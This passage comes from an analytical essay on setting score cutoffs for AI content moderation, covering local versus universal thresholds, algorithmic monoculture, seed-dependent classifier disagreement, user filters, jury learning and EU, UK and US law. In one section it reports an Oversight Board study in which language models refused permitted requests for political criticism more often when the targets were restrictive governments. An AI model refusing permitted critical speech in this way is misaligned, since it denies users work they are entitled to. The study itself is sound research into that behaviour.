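In the game, a sexual message may come from an adult looking for a victim, while a wrongful block removes one line of a player's chat. On the forum, members come to describe the abuse they suffered, and having such a post blocked could feel like being silenced again. An insulting reply could drive the same person away from the only place where they have talked about it. The news site tolerates more insults because readers need to be able to criticise politicians harshly.

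People could dispute every ratio in the table, but it is hard to think of plausible ratios that would give the game and the forum the same cutoff for sexual content. The forum has the loosest cutoff for sexual content and the strictest for insults, so no single setting between "strict" and "lenient" would suit it. Under a common cutoff of 0.5, the forum would delete a member's post that scored 0.7. By the forum's weights, the expected loss is 2.7 (0.3 × 9) from deleting that post and 0.7 from leaving it up.

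Local cutoffs aren't always enough. A general classifier for sexual content may give a survivor's post the same high score as pornography, and no cutoff can separate two messages with the same score. A forum that hosts survivors' posts also needs its own definition of what it forbids. Hate speech raises the same difficulty. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) notes that its definitions differ across legal, platform and research contexts.

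Deployers may also have a right to choose. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own moderation standards. On this view, the forum's cutoffs help express what kind of community it is. Brown also quotes the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who argues that companies such as Facebook and YouTube control public forums and therefore owe their users neutrality. Both views are plausible if the duty of neutrality depends on a platform's size. A survivors' forum isn't a public square, but a platform's claim to set its own rules weakens as its users have fewer alternatives.

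### What a universal standard would offer

Under a universal standard, a harmless post that passes on one site would also pass on others, and users wouldn't have to learn each site's limits by breaking them. Meta's employees objected to its regional cutoffs on similar grounds.

Giving every deployment the same numerical cutoff wouldn't create a common standard, because scores from different classifiers mean different things. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content, and *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that the choice of model strongly affected how often verdicts differed from human labels. A common standard would have to define each harm and set the chance of harm that justifies a block, and every deployer would have to recalibrate its scores to match.

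Equality also matters less between services than within one. A library and a football ground have different rules about noise, and few people find that unfair, because they can choose where to go. This reasoning doesn't apply to pupils who use a school's chatbot, employees on a company's messaging system or people who apply for benefits online, because they can't choose a different service.

Deployers of these services also have an incentive to over-block. A school risks little by blocking a harmless story about a gay character, because the pupil probably won't complain. If the filter lets the story through, one angry parent can cause trouble. A school that sets its own weights will probably count the parent's complaint and ignore the pupil's loss, so its cutoff will reflect the preferences of the people who run the system rather than its users. This is a better reason to limit local choice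 than equality between services.

Supporters of a universal standard can also argue that it would make audits easier. If one service wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages and another blocks 6%, an auditor can't tell whether the gap comes from the classifiers or the cutoffs. A universal cutoff would help, but so would a common test in which providers publish error rates by group at several cutoffs on the same set of messages. Deployers could then publish which cutoff they use.

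### When every service makes the same mistake

A uniform standard can harm the same people repeatedly. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an employer doesn't wrong an applicant merely by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason, since employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if many employers use the same flawed algorithm, it shuts the same person out of job after job. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. This can happen without a monopoly, because different companies' algorithms may pick up the same quirks when trained on the same data.

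Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose three classifiers each wrongly block 10% of harmless messages. If their errors were independent, all three would block the same harmless message 0.1% of the time. If this happens 2% of the time, the ratio is 20. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), this line of work supports the idea that sharing a foundation model or training data leads systems to exclude the same people. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that sharing is common partly because few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems.

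Creel and Hellman write about jobs and loans, and they consider the problem less serious in less important areas of life. Having one comment blocked matters less than being refused a loan. But a disabled creator who earns a living from videos could lose that income if every platform's classifier made the same mistake about them.

The main reply to critics of shared algorithms comes from Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They argue that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. They accept that this reasoning fails if employers hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they think that is unrealistic because it would mean that using more algorithms creates more jobs. In moderation, however, a fixed threshold is normal, and a site doesn't have to block one message because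 it let another through, so this reply does little to defend a shared classifier there.

To see what diversity would change, suppose someone posts the same message on ten sites, each of which wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages and misses 20% of abusive ones.

| | Ten sites share a classifier and cutoff | Ten sites make independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every site blocks a harmless message | 5% | Almost never |
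| At least one site blocks a harmless message | 5% | 40% |
| At least one site lets an abusive message through | 20% | 89% |

The average number of errors is the same in both columns. Diversity spreads the wrongful blocks over more speakers, so almost nobody loses every outlet, but it also helps an abuser who tries one site after another. How much this hurts the target depends on the abuse. Posting someone's home address on even one site may endanger them, while an insult on one site probably hurts less than the same insult on ten. Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two columns.

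Letting each site choose its own cutoff does little to keep the same harmless messages from being blocked everywhere if all the sites use the same classifier. If a harmless message in African American English (AAE) scores 0.95, sites with cutoffs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all block it. Some sites would need a different classifier for the author to have another chance of getting the message through.

One advantage of a shared classifier, Hedden and Raghavan suggest, is that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. In moderation, one correction could then help speakers on every site, if someone looks for the error and the provider fixes it. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one that uses the information in all of them, though they doubt this is practical. A combined classifier would probably make fewer errors, but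 every site would still share the errors that remained.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also reduce the overall quality of decisions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one user alone. But in the paper's model, employers compete for the same applicants. Sites don't compete for the right to block a message, so the result may not apply to moderation.

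### Equally accurate models can disagree

Anyone who imposed one classifier on everyone would also have to choose between models that are about equally accurate but label some texts differently. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the ToxiGen sentences. They changed only the random seed, which affects some of the classifier's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a public model and ran them on four collections of text. For 34% of the texts, at least two versions gave opposite labels. The figure was 24% for 16 versions of another classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

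Gomez and colleagues' comparison to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases overstates the problem, because a text counts even if only one of the 35 versions differs from the rest. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on only 8% of texts, and where there was any disagreement, the average split was about 86% to 14%. The texts were also unusually hard. The public model, the best of eight the researchers compared, was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four collections.

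Still, the versions sometimes disagreed about texts on which human annotators were unanimous. They also disagreed more about some targets than others. The ToxiGen-trained versions gave conflicting verdicts on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts attacking women or men. The versions trained on Jigsaw's data disagreed about racist texts more than twice as often as about texts attacking women or men, so the random seed had more influence on whether people were protected from racism than from sexism.

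Creel and Hellman recommend choosing at random among several good classifiers for each decision, so that the same person isn't always rejected. This suits job applications better than moderation, because an abuser can post again. If 86% of versions would block an abusive message and the site picks a version at random each time, someone who posts it ten times has a 78% chance of getting it through at least once. A majority vote among the versions would prevent this, but it would wrongly block the same speakers every time. A site that can afford to run several versions could instead send the messages they disagree on to a human reviewer.

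### Whose norms are local?

Letting each deployment choose its own cutoff can also mean deferring to a country's norms, including those that protect its government from criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether language models treat requests about such countries differently.

In March 2026, the researchers put seven kinds of request to ten commercial models from six companies. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or the government in one of ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising people in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United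 States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

The researchers made each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and turned off the cloud companies' additional content filters. An automated classifier labelled the refusals, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the others. For both groups, they refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests involving violence. The difference therefore appeared only when users asked for critical material, and it varied widely between models.

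The Oversight Board can't say what caused the difference. It could come from training data, later safety training, or companies' deliberate choices. Some models cited laws against insulting a monarch, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Concern for users' safety may be part of the cause. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for restrictive governments and 12% for permissive ones. That advice may make much more sense for someone in Bangkok than for someone in Brisbane. Models also refused unusually often for Taiwan, so laws against criticism can't fully explain the difference.

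The study's results show that restrictions like those in one country can affect users elsewhere through a shared model. Australia's norms would have allowed the flyers. A deployer couldn't have removed the model's refusals by loosening the cloud filters, because the researchers had already turned the filters off. The study measured refusals rather than cutoffs, and it didn't test what happens when a deployer follows the norms of its own users' country.

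The best argument against deferring to local norms is that the people who live under them may not have chosen them. If a country jails people for insulting its king, its law is weak evidence of how its citizens would weigh a blocked criticism against a missed insult. A low cutoff for criticism of the king would protect a powerful person by blocking more speech from people who can't safely object. Local norms deserve more weight where the people affected by wrongful blocking and those affected by missed harm both helped set the norms.

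### Letting readers choose

A deployer could instead let each user choose their own cutoff. In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that gave gamers sliders for categories of abuse in voice chat, such as misogyny and aggression. Some people objected to treating racism as a setting to turn up and down. One trans gamer welcomed the tool as easier than muting people one by one.

In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues asked 24 social media users to try an on-off switch for toxicity, two kinds of slider and a word filter on a simulated feed. Many avoided strict settings because they feared missing relevant posts. Some couldn't tell what the levels on a slider meant, and one who tried a five-level slider saw little difference between the two lowest levels or between the two highest. Others didn't want to spend their free time adjusting a filter.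 Jhaver and colleagues also cite a representative survey of 983 US internet users in which a narrow majority (52.4%) preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech.

A personal filter makes a wrongful block less damaging, since one reader's strict setting doesn't hide the post from anyone else. But most of this benefit disappears if few people change the default. Suppose 90% of readers keep a default cutoff of 0.5 and the rest choose a cutoff above 0.6. A harmless post that scores 0.6 then loses 90% of its readers. Brown argues that making speech very hard to see needs justification, just as removing it does, and a strict default seems to need justification too.

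A personal filter can protect the target from harm that comes from reading a message, as with an insult, but not from harm that comes from other people reading it, as with a home address, a false accusation or a call to attack someone. The filter may even put the target in more danger by hiding the warning. Most of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to remove the worst content whatever settings individuals chose. Some pointed out that children and people with few technical skills might not be able to set a filter.

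Users also depend on whoever produces the labels. On Bluesky, a social network, they can subscribe to labelling services and decide whether to hide the posts those services label. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* that users of systems such as Bluesky and Mastodon still pick from presets, with categories and thresholds defined by someone else.

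They argue that no single boundary can cover harms that depend on a person's life. One woman they interviewed was devastated by a friend's pregnancy announcement soon after her miscarriage. They built a browser extension that lets users describe what they want to avoid, then blurs, redraws or rewrites only that part of a post. This is a good use of personal control, because the announcement is harmless to almost everyone else and the friend's other readers can still see it.

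### Giving communities seats on a jury

A site still has to make some decisions for everyone, such as whether to remove a post. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose deciding openly whose judgment should count. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a large dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity, from 0 to 4. The deployer sets the makeup of a 12-seat jury by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The software draws many juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating and combines the results. The deployer can also change the makeup by subject, for example by adding Black jurors when a tweet carries the hashtag #blm.

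The jurors never see the comment, so the method depends on predicting their ratings accurately. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The ordinary classifier had predicted their ratings much less accurately than those of white annotators, and the new model removed most of that difference.

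Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable responses, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-white annotators in the original dataset, where 74% of annotators were white. The new juries changed 14% of verdicts. This is good evidence that the choice of jurors affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. Two-thirds of the moderators were white, and no community chose its own jurors.

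Someone still has to set a cutoff. In one version of the method, a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average rating is above 1. Suppose Black jurors would rate a post with a reclaimed slur 0, and everyone else would rate it 1.5. With two Black jurors out of 12, the average is 1.25 and the site blocks the post. With four, the average is exactly 1 and the post stays up. Raising the cutoff to 1.3 would also keep the post up, but it would let through attacks on Black people that the original jury rated 1.2. Changing the jury can separate the reclaimed slur from those attacks, which no cutoff on the original ratings could do.

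The deployer must also decide how to divide jury seats between speakers and targets. If a post in AAE seems to insult gay people, jurors who speak AAE may know whether it was a joke between friends, while gay jurors may know how it feels to receive it. A deployer that wants to over-block can choose jurors who will probably agree. Outsiders can at least object if the deployer has to publish the jury's composition.

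### A common floor with local cutoffs above it

A mixed design would require every deployer to act against the gravest harms, let each choose its own cutoffs for everything else, and limit how far error rates may differ between groups. No one seems to have proposed the whole design, but each part has supporters. Most of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed wanted a common minimum standard, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh assume that platforms must remove clearly illegal content. Google already combines fixed protections with adjustable filters in Gemini, and Cloudflare argued for local thresholds when it released its image-matching tool. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal error rates between groups, and a maximum gap is a looser version of their rule.

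The floor would work better as a shared definition than as a shared cutoff. If every service had to block posts that scored above 0.2 as possible threats, the survivors' forum would lose many posts that quote an abuser's words. The forum could protect its members better by holding those posts for a moderator. Regulators or industry bodies could instead set a maximum miss rate on a common test of grave content and let each deployer decide how to meet it.

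A floor could also bring back monoculture where wrongful blocks do the most damage. If every service used the same classifier for child sexual abuse images, a parent could lose all their accounts at once over an innocent photograph. The floor would need a shared appeals process, so that one successful challenge corrected the error on every service.

The measure used to limit gaps between groups could decide which cutoff a deployer may use. On the invented platform from earlier sections, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 narrows the gap in false-positive rates from 4 percentage points to 1.5 but increases the ratio between those rates from 3 to 4. If those are the only two cutoffs available, a limit of 3 points would force the platform to use 0.8, while a maximum ratio of 3.5 would force it to use 0.5. The platform would miss 150 more abusive messages a day at 0.8 than at 0.5. The limit should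 also cover misses, or a deployer could comply by raising its cutoff until it blocked almost nothing.

Small deployers would struggle to show that they complied. In the earlier example of 100 test messages for each of ten groups, chance alone produced an average gap of about 9 points, so a system that treats every group equally would usually exceed a 5-point limit. Providers could run larger tests for their customers, but the same classifier can make very different errors on different sites. It would make sense to apply the limit first to providers and to the largest deployers, which can collect enough messages from their own users.

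Some choices would remain arbitrary. There are good reasons to reject a gap of 20 points, but hardly any to prefer a limit of 3 points to one of 4. People would also disagree about which harms belong in the floor and which groups to compare. Even if they agreed, two versions of one classifier could pass the same test at the same cutoff and still classify a particular post differently because their random seeds differed. Anyone whose post is wrongly blocked should therefore be able to appeal to a human reviewer who judges the post without seeing its score.

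## What do law and human rights standards ask of whoever sets the cutoff?

None of the main EU, UK or US laws on online speech sets the score that should trigger a block. Legislators do set other numbers, such as the one-hour deadline in an EU regulation for platforms to remove terrorist content after an official order. European law mostly governs how platforms choose cutoffs and explain their choices, while the US Constitution limits how far governments can interfere with those choices. International human rights standards can count against some cutoffs but can't determine which one is right.

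### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to the rights of everyone involved. That includes both a post's author and the people it attacks, so a platform would have trouble defending a cutoff it chose by counting only wrongful blocking or only missed harm.

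Under Article 20, users can challenge the removal of their posts, and people who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. Software may make the first decision, but platforms can't decide these complaints by software alone. Meta's handling of the Gaza hospital video, where software also rejected the appeal, would have broken this rule if the user had been in the EU.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and accepts cases about posts left up as well as posts removed. Platforms don't have to follow its rulings. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, 2025).

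Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) add duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess how their systems, including moderation, contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and they must reduce those risks. They must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. A sharp change to a cutoff might count as such a feature, though the DSA doesn't mention cutoffs.

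A lower cutoff can reduce one of these risks while increasing another. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes an EU report that lists automated detection among the notable measures against systemic risk. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, Meta's risk report refers to correcting over-enforcement in late 2024.

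### What platforms disclose about their errors

Article 15 requires services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the software catches, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall.

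The template also requires platforms to describe the "parameters" of automated tools, which could include cutoffs, but it doesn't require their values. Platforms are expected to describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories, only "where possible".

The first reports on this template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports from eight large platforms.

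| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages (the paper also says by country) |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
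| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

YouTube's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure. Its software was right about 98.9% of posts while missing 99.85% of the harmful ones. If all three figures come from the same set of posts, they also reveal what share of those posts was harmful:

share harmful = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

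For YouTube this is about 1.1%, so software that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. For TikTok it is about 96%, which suggests that TikTok tested its software mainly on posts it already suspected. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89%. They may be averages over several classifiers or countries. So the table doesn't show that TikTok protects targets better than Facebook.

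The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (March 2026) that the new template made it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The format of the reports is easier to compare than their contents. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but it sent only 170,000 records of such actions to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

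The language figures also leave out many of the people most likely to suffer from errors. Arabic and Turkish aren't official EU languages, and the template doesn't separate dialects. Trujillo and colleagues report no breakdown by dialect, race or any other demographic category. Platforms had to publish their reports for the first half of 2026 by the end of August.

Outside the DSA, Meta has published its global "enforcement precision" since its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A company can usually improve precision by removing less. On the invented platform, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 increases precision from 63% to 79% but more than doubles the number of misses.

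### UK rules on detection technology

The UK's Online Safety Act comes closest to setting a legal threshold for blocking. Services must treat content as illegal when they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, whether software or a person makes the judgment. Parliament didn't attach a probability to this phrase, so several cutoffs could satisfy it. The Act also requires services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression.

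Ofcom, the regulator, recommends in its codes that some services compare images with a database of known child sexual abuse material. It says these services should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, but gives no figure for either. In June 2025 it proposed that more services use "proactive technology", which looks for harmful content before anyone reports it, where sufficiently accurate tools exist. The proposal covers harms such as grooming, fraud and encouraging suicide, and leaves services to configure the tools. Ofcom planned to make its final decisions in 2026.

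### Constitutional limits in the United States

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted platforms' freedom to remove posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid, but the majority said the First Amendment protects platforms' expressive choices about their main feeds. A law that required Facebook to use a cutoff of 0.7 for blocking hate speech would interfere with such a choice and suppress a lot of speech that is legal in the United States.

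Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that laws requiring platforms to moderate content or disclose how they recommend it are probably unconstitutional too. The ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) supports part of this argument. A federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't force platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, and the state later agreed not to enforce those requirements.

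A law that only required platforms to publish error rates might have a better chance of surviving a court challenge, because courts more readily accept rules that compel purely factual statements. But calculating those rates requires someone to decide which blocks were wrongful, and a platform could argue that publishing them forces it to adopt the government's view of hate speech.

*Moody* also left open whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means, a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a separate opinion. A company that sets its own cutoff and can explain it seems to have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that accepts a provider's default.

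Protecting platforms' choices does not protect users from them. Evelyn Aswad and Paolo Carozza, two of the Oversight Board's co-chairs, therefore look to international law in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Aswad & Carozza on Global Free Expression Standards for Content Moderation* (2026).

### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds only states, but under UN principles businesses should also respect human rights. ECNL (2025), a European centre for nonprofit law, argues that these rights give developers, deployers, regulators and civil society a common baseline for judging moderation by language models.

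**Legality** means that people must be able to find out the rules and predict how they apply. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses speed limits to explain the difference between rules and standards. "No more than 50 mph" is a rule, while "don't drive recklessly" is a standard that someone has to interpret. Publishing a cutoff of 0.8 only partly satisfies legality. It is as precise as a speed limit, and drivers can check their speed, but users can't tell which side of the cutoff a message is on without knowing the score it will get.

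Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's written hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years, while AI enforces it more like a standard. They say language models in effect apply "rules by the millions", tiny distinctions that nobody wrote down or could check. To meet the legality requirement, a platform would do better to publish clear definitions with examples and tell each blocked user which rule the software applied.

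**Necessity** means choosing the least restrictive measure that works. If blurring a doubtful post protects its target nearly as well as deleting it, the platform should blur it. This supports using separate cutoffs for blurring and deletion, as in the earlier example. A low cutoff is also harder to justify where a better classifier or a quick human check would prevent the same harm with fewer wrongful blocks.

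**Proportionality** means that the benefit must justify the damage. This can rule out extreme choices. For example, a cutoff that balanced PolyGuard's errors in Arabic would misjudge about 44% of both the harmless and the hateful test sentences. Deleting posts automatically with that cutoff would be very hard to defend. But proportionality doesn't establish whether a miss is two or three times as bad as a wrongful block, so it can't settle whether the cutoff should be 0.6 or 0.7.

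### Incitement and the Rabat Plan

International law goes further for incitement. Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, which grew out of UN expert workshops and dates from 2012, gives six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime:

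- the social and political context
- the speaker's position and influence
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the speech
- its extent, including how public it is and how many people it reaches
- the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might happen

The Rabat Plan calls this a high threshold, but deciding whether a post meets it takes a judgment about all six factors, not a number. A classifier that reads only a message's text has direct evidence of just one factor, content and form. Suppose a militia leader with a million followers and a teenager with ten both post "They should be driven out of here." The classifier gives both posts the same score, but the leader's is much more likely to be incitement, especially if it appears the night before a march.

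A platform could use a lower cutoff for sending posts to reviewers when an account has a large audience, or during elections and riots. Turning the six Rabat factors into points and adding them up would be a mistake, because the likelihood of violence may depend on how the factors combine. Rabat's threshold is meant for criminal law, so a survivors' forum can reasonably remove insults that no state should punish.

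### Who should take part, and what should they see?

York and McSherry (2026) make eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. They want companies to use automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them, and to explain when and how they use it. They also want companies to audit their systems and vendors, paying particular attention to low-resource languages, marginalized communities and conflict zones, and to publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights.

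The other recommendations are that people should decide appeals promptly, and that lawmakers shouldn't require automated moderation or dictate technical choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. The advice to lawmakers would rule out most cutoffs set by law and conflicts with at least the spirit of Ofcom's proposal.

EFF also relies on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that allow companies to automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. This requirement is sensible but no more precise than the law, so deployers should have to say how much confidence they require and what evidence they have.

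One of EFF's own examples shows why published error rates need definitions. EFF writes that, according to leaked documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of the removals were wrong or that Meta removed 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The first is far more plausible, but a reader can't tell from the sentence.

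A useful disclosure would give the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the precision at the current cutoff, broken down by language and by the main affected groups. It should also say which messages the deployer tested and who labelled them. The cutoff's numerical value matters less, since classifiers use different scales. But deployers should publish the date of each change to the cutoff and the reason for it, or outsiders will mistake a looser cutoff for better software.

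Both speakers and targets should help weigh the errors before the deployer chooses a cutoff, because they notice different problems. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with text that uses a juice-box emoji as code for Jews. A classifier that can't detect the code might score the text near zero, in which case no reasonable cutoff on that score would catch it. A group of African American English (AAE) speakers could be just as useful in spotting harmless phrases that score too high.

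CyberWell was responding to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which invited public comments on how to test language models, when to send cases to human reviewers and how appeals should work. Open invitations like this favour organisations with staff who can write submissions. A platform that wants to hear from people who left after abuse or repeated wrongful blocks will have to look for them and should probably pay them.

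The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. When Meta announced the system in March, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the chance of fewer wrongful removals in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They asked Meta for regular audits, independent oversight and published test results from different cultures and conflict zones. The Board can press for these but can't impose a cutoff, because its decisions on individual posts bind Meta but its policy recommendations only require a response.

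### Finding the errors that nobody appeals

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they are a poor way to measure how many mistakes affect each group. Suppose the invented platform uses a cutoff of 0.8 and wrongly blocks 45 messages in the standard variety and 20 in the dialect. If users appeal 40% of the wrongful blocks in the standard variety but only 10% of those in the dialect, and every appeal succeeds, the platform restores 18 messages in the standard variety and 2 in the dialect. Dialect speakers account for 10% of the known mistakes but 31% of all mistakes. Users also can't appeal if they don't know that software hid their comment.

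Random samples don't depend on who complains. Reviewers should label a sample of blocked messages to find wrongful blocks and a sample of passed messages to find misses, without seeing the scores. The second sample needs careful design because abuse is rare. At a cutoff of 0.8, a random 400 of the 10,185 messages that passed would include only about ten abusive ones.

The platform could instead take 200 from the 325 messages that scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and 200 from the rest. Reviewers would find about 92 abusive messages in the first batch and two in the second. To estimate the total number of misses, the platform must weight each batch by the size of the group it came from. Splitting the sample this way barely improves the estimate of the total, but it shows quite precisely how much abuse a cutoff of 0.5 would catch and how many harmless messages it would block.

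Sampling also takes much less work than having people check everything. Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions in the EU on its own initiative to enforce its terms in the second half of 2025, or more than 900,000 a day. If users appealed 1% of them, human reviewers would have to decide over 9,000 appeals a day, which is a large but possible job for a company of Meta's size.

### When should emergency settings end?

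In April 2020, EFF warned platforms that the automation they were adopting during the pandemic should be temporary. By July 2026, it described automated moderation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but an emergency setting with no end date can easily become the normal one. Meta still hadn't restored its old cutoffs two months after the October 2023 attack.

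Under the DSA, the Commission can require the largest platforms to take special measures in a serious crisis for up to three months, and can extend them for up to three more. This limit doesn't apply to changes that platforms make on their own, but they could adopt a similar limit for emergency cutoffs. The old cutoff would return automatically unless a named manager renewed the emergency one and published fresh evidence. Three months seems too long for a cutoff, because reviewers can tell within days, from a sample of newly blocked posts, whether the change is working. When the emergency ends, the platform should also restore the harmless posts it blocked under the emergency cutoff and cancel any resulting penalties.

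### Objections

**Publishing cutoffs may help abusers.** Someone who can get a message's score, as anyone can with OpenAI's free endpoint, could keep rewriting an insult until it scored just below a published cutoff. But secrecy offers limited protection. If the cutoff lies between 0.5 and 1, an abuser who knows the scores can locate it to within about 0.03 by posting four test messages, each chosen to halve the range. A platform could publish error rates straight away, give auditors the exact cutoff and release it to everyone else later. Secrecy makes more sense for spam, where senders can run thousands of tests and have money at stake.

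**Small deployers can't afford this.** The DSA's transparency reporting rules already exempt most firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A hobby forum shouldn't have to commission an audit, but it could still publish its rules, name its classifier and cutoff, and have a person answer complaints. The classifier's provider could do the testing by group. EFF's advice to audit vendors regularly is realistic for a large platform, but a small one would have to rely on the provider's published results.

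**Measuring errors by group requires sensitive data.** EU data protection law generally bars companies from processing data about people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A platform that guessed these traits for every user to check its fairness would create a dangerous list, especially in countries that persecute gay people.

Much of the testing doesn't need such a list. A platform can test harmless and harmful messages written by paid volunteers in each dialect, or compare posts by the group they mention. To learn how often it wrongly blocks real users, it could invite a sample of them to tell an independent researcher their background, and the researcher would publish only totals. People who distrust the platform may refuse, so the results could understate the problem for the groups it has treated worst.
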